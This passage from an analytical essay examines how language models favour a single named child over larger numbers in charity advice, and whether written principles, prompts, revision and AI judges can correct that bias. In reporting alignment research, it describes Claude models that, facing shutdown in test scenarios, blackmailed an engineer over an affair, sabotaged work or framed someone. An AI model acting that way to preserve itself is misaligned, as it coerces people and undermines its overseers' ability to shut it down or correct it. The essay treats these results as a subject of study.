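Suppose a developer adopts this principle: "Weigh how many are affected and by how much; keep warmth in the wording." The model first writes the vivid answer that recommends Rosa's operation. It might then criticise that answer for mentioning 20 other children but giving no reason, apart from a touching scene, for putting one child ahead of them. The natural revision is the vivid answer that recommends the programme, with its row of six-year-olds rubbing their eyes.

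This revision step could weaken carry-over, which does harm only if most of the model's vivid answers favour the single child. In the earlier example, three-quarters of the vivid answers recommended the operation. Suppose fine-tuning on revised answers reverses this, so that three-quarters recommend the programme. The developer then uses the same reward model, with λ still at 0.1.

| Answer | Start, without revision | After reinforcement learning | Start, with revision | After reinforcement learning |
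|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid-one | 30% | 62% | 10% | 21% |
| Plain-one | 10% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| Vivid-many | 10% | 21% | 30% | 62% |
| Plain-many | 50% | 14% | 50% | 14% |

The share of final answers that recommend the operation is 65% without revision and 24% with it, although the reward model is the same and still gives higher scores to vivid writing.

The AI judge could also help by labelling pairs of answers to questions that raters seldom see. AI labels are cheap, so a developer could add tens of thousands of pairs about donations, disasters and public health.

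A few AI labels might not outweigh human ratings that favour the other answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the vivid answer about Rosa to the plain answer recommending the programme, while the AI judge gives the vivid answer only a 10% chance of being better. If the judge supplies half the labels for such pairs, the vivid answer's average falls to 35%, and the plain answer leads by about 0.6 points. If the judge supplies only a tenth, the average is 55%, which reinforcement learning could still raise to 88%, as in the earlier calculation.

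The principle also includes both attention to numbers and warmth but doesn't rank them. A judge comparing a warm answer that favors one child with a dry answer that favors 20 could reasonably choose either. The developer would have to add that the recommendation matters more than warmth.

### Telling a model about the bias

Four of Raiyan's ten experiments also changed the prompt in ways that might have affected the models' judgement. Each trial showed the model either the appeal for a named child or the statistics, but not both.

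The second experiment, with 3,798 answers, used the lesson that Small and colleagues had given to donors in Pennsylvania. After reading it, the models gave the named child as much as before but gave 18 cents less in response to the statistics, so the gap widened from 36 cents to 54. Only GPT-OSS-20B responded as we might hope, giving less to the child and no less to the statistical victims.

This is nearly the opposite of the human result, although Raiyan describes it as a close replication. In people, the lesson reduced gifts to the girl and hardly affected gifts in response to the statistics. The lesson didn't make either people or models more generous to large numbers of victims. The models did know about the bias, recognising the identifiable victim effect 94.5% of the time when asked about it at the end.

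The third experiment used a prompt closer to a written principle. One version called it irrational to favour identifiable victims and told the model to give where its money could "do the most good". The identifiable-victim effect was still 0.27 (Cohen's d), compared with 0.35 and 0.30 in two versions that only described the bias. These differences were no larger than chance would produce. The instruction raised gifts to both the child and the statistical victims.

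The instruction may have failed because of the design. A model that sees only one appeal can't move money from the child to the larger group, so it may take an instruction to do the most good as encouragement to give more. A user who asks a model to choose between Rosa's operation and the programme lets it compare the two.

The results also vary too much between experiments to support fine distinctions. The lesson in the second experiment and one version of the prompt in the third had almost the same wording. The spread of the answers implies an effect of about 0.55 after the lesson in the second experiment, but the effect in the third was 0.35. That gap is larger than any between the three versions in the third experiment. The paper's summary table also lists the lesson as having reduced the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, although the detailed results show that the effect grew.

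### Telling a model how to think

In the fifth experiment, the appeal followed either five arithmetic problems or five questions about feelings, such as what the word "home" brings to mind. Models gave the named child $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the questions about feelings. The opening questions made little difference to how much models gave in response to the statistics. Small and colleagues had found the same pattern in people.

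Raiyan concludes that arithmetic weakens the effect, but every model did either the arithmetic or the questions about feelings, so we can't tell which exercise changed the gifts. In two other experiments with similar appeals and no exercise, models gave the child $2.94 and $3.00. The questions about feelings therefore probably caused most of the difference. If so, a user who chats about a new grandchild before asking about charities could get different advice from one who has just asked for help with a spreadsheet.

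The sixth experiment, with 8,238 answers, was the largest of these four and produced the most useful result. Some prompts included instructions for the model to think step by step before answering, with suggestions about what to consider.

| What the prompt told the model to think about | Named child | Statistics | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, how many people could be helped and the best use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
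| The victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The general instruction to think step by step more than doubled the effect, even though it mentioned how many people could be helped. Only the instruction to calculate lives per dollar and total welfare removed the effect. A written principle might therefore work if it requires a specific comparison, but do no good if it only requires a model to "consider" the number of people.

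The effect disappeared because the instruction to count lives raised gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents and gifts to the child by only 15 cents. Unlike Small and colleagues' donors, the models gave more to both, so counting lives doesn't have to make models less generous.

Raiyan suggests that ordinary step-by-step reasoning strengthens the effect because each sympathetic sentence leads to another, but has not yet checked this against what the models wrote. The required format may also have interfered. It put the donation on the first line and the explanation on the last, so a model that followed it strictly might have named a sum before writing any reasoning. The same instruction also had very different effects across models. With the general instruction, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct gave the child $5 nearly every time, while GPT-OSS-20B gave clearly more in response to the statistics.

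In all four experiments, the model had instructions to answer "as a person would", so some of the bias could come from imitating human donors, and a model acting as an adviser might behave differently. The experiments show that a prompt can remove the preference for a named child, but not that it can correct scope neglect, because none of them changed the number of victims while keeping the description the same.

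Raiyan recommends that organisations using models to allocate aid include similar instructions about cost-effectiveness in their prompts. They could do this without waiting for a developer to retrain the model. But most people who ask a chatbot where to send $3,000 won't write such a prompt, so the developer would have to train the model to consider cost-effectiveness by default.

### From prompts to training

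The best evidence on training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attempt to stop Claude models from behaving badly in fictional emergencies. In one test, the model reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds emails about the engineer's affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4, by then an older model, on several kinds of example and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

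| Training examples | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 in which an AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar ones in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Advice to users with moral dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour had little effect until the examples included reasons. Training on advice to users worked best, although the dilemmas were the users' and not the AI's. It also needed only about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of examples that resembled the test. Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer to each user and then revising it using the relevant part of the constitution. Skipping the revision removed nearly all the benefit.

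This is encouraging for charity advice, where the user also has a decision to make. A developer might get better results from a few thousand answers that explain why 20 children matter more than one, and when they might not, than from a much larger set that just recommends the programme every time.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios that closely resembled the test improved the test results but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Similarly, a model trained on hundreds of questions like the one about Rosa might recommend the programme whenever a sick child appears, yet still ignore the numbers when it divides a flood-relief budget. A fair test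 would have to use decisions quite unlike those in the training examples.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. We don't know whether a model would keep following a principle about numbers if later training used a reward model that gave higher scores to vivid stories.

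Teaching a model the written principles before fine-tuning may help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first learned from different specifications. In principle, the same warm example answers could teach one model to tell moving stories and another to explain a sound choice kindly, depending on what each had learned about warmth beforehand. Nobody seems to have tried this with charity advice.

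Success against blackmail may not carry over to scope neglect, which is much harder to correct. Almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, and a judge can recognise it in a single answer.

### Would the judge follow the principle?

An AI judge that shared the models' preference for a named child could read a principle about the number of people affected and still find reasons to prefer the story about Rosa.

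*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI judges follow written preferences when differences in style could interfere. The judges were four general language models and two reward models. Each was given a description of an imaginary user's values and favourite style, and had to pick which of two answers the user would prefer. The answers could differ in the values they expressed, for example on religion or immigration, and in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

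When the description contained only the relevant preferences, a strong model chose correctly more than 99% of the time, partly because the researchers had kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. When it contained the user's full profile, with about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best of the six judges was right only about 75% of the time. The judges often failed to apply the relevant statement even though the profile still included it.

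Claude's constitution is more than 70 pages long, and a judge applying all of it at once might overlook a sentence about numbers. The developer can avoid this by showing the judge only the part that applies to each answer, as Kutasov and colleagues did when Claude revised its advice.

The judges had more trouble choosing between an answer that matched the user's values in a style the user disliked and one with the right style but the wrong values. When the prompt didn't mention which mattered more, they favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points, choosing it about two times in three. The result was similar when the researchers cut the description to four statements about values and four about style. Judges did better when the prompt put values first, which is a good reason to rank the two halves of the principle about numbers and warmth.

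But when Ghate and colleagues gave the judges no information about the user, the judges tended to prefer formal, difficult answers rather than warm ones, and most also preferred long ones. Without further instructions, such a judge might favour a dry comparison of charities over a moving story. That would be good for the 20 children, but a grieving user would get a colder answer than they needed. The six judges are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different preferences.

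A single biased judge can repeat the same error in every label, whereas biased raters differ from one another, so some of their errors cancel out. But the judge is much easier to test and correct. A developer can show it the two plain answers about Rosa and the programme, change the number of children from two to 2,000, and see whether its choice becomes more confident. If it doesn't, the developer can rewrite the judge's instructions, perhaps to ask for the cost per child first, and relabel the whole dataset in a day, which is far less time than it would take to retrain a thousand raters.

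There is a little direct evidence that an AI judge with a specific instruction can do better than a general measure of approval. Kutasov and colleagues chose training examples for the blackmail tests in two ways, using either an AI judge that looked for the particular misconduct or the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF. The reward model's examples gave worse results. The researchers think the reward model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such unusual situations. It could also be a poor guide to choices between one life and many.

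### Who decides what the principle means?

Written principles still depend on the judgement of the people who write them. Anyone who writes a principle about numbers takes a side in the dispute over whether we may favour one known person. The constitution's credits also list several Claude models as contributors, so a bias in earlier models could affect the text as well as the labels.

Still, raters take sides too, and nobody can read their reasons, whereas readers can criticise a published principle. Anthropic says it publishes Claude's constitution partly so that readers can tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended. If Claude ignored the number of people helped, critics could cite a clear statement that it shouldn't, or point out that there isn't one.

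A strict rule would be easy to check but would sometimes lead to terrible advice. A model following the rule "Always recommend the option that helps the most people" would tell Rosa's father to spend his $3,000 on other people's children. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules, partly because training on a narrow rule can have broad effects on a model's character. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions, even when that isn't in the user's interest. A model trained on it might conclude that it cares more about avoiding blame than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained always to recommend what helps the most people might become cold towards users whose questions have nothing to do with how many people are helped.

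The constitution also shows how to separate tone from substance. In one example, a user whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight and that the user's grief reflects how much they cared. A reply to someone who wants to donate in memory of a brother could be just as gentle and still say honestly which malaria charity saves more lives.

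A better principle for the $3,000 question might therefore read:

> If the user wants to do as much good as possible and mentions no personal tie, recommend the option likely to achieve the most, counting how many people benefit and how much each one gains. Give the figures for the alternatives. Then make the wording as warm as the situation calls for.

This version puts the recommendation before the tone, allows for Rosa's father, and lets a user who just wants to help Rosa do so knowing the facts.

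Even this leaves the judge much to interpret. The programme would treat 1,000 children and save the sight of 20. A judge that took "how many people benefit" to mean everyone who received treatment would overstate the programme's benefit by a factor of 50. It might also prefer a campaign that hands leaflets to 100,000 parents over either option. A model trained on those labels would give bad advice even though it responded strongly to numbers.
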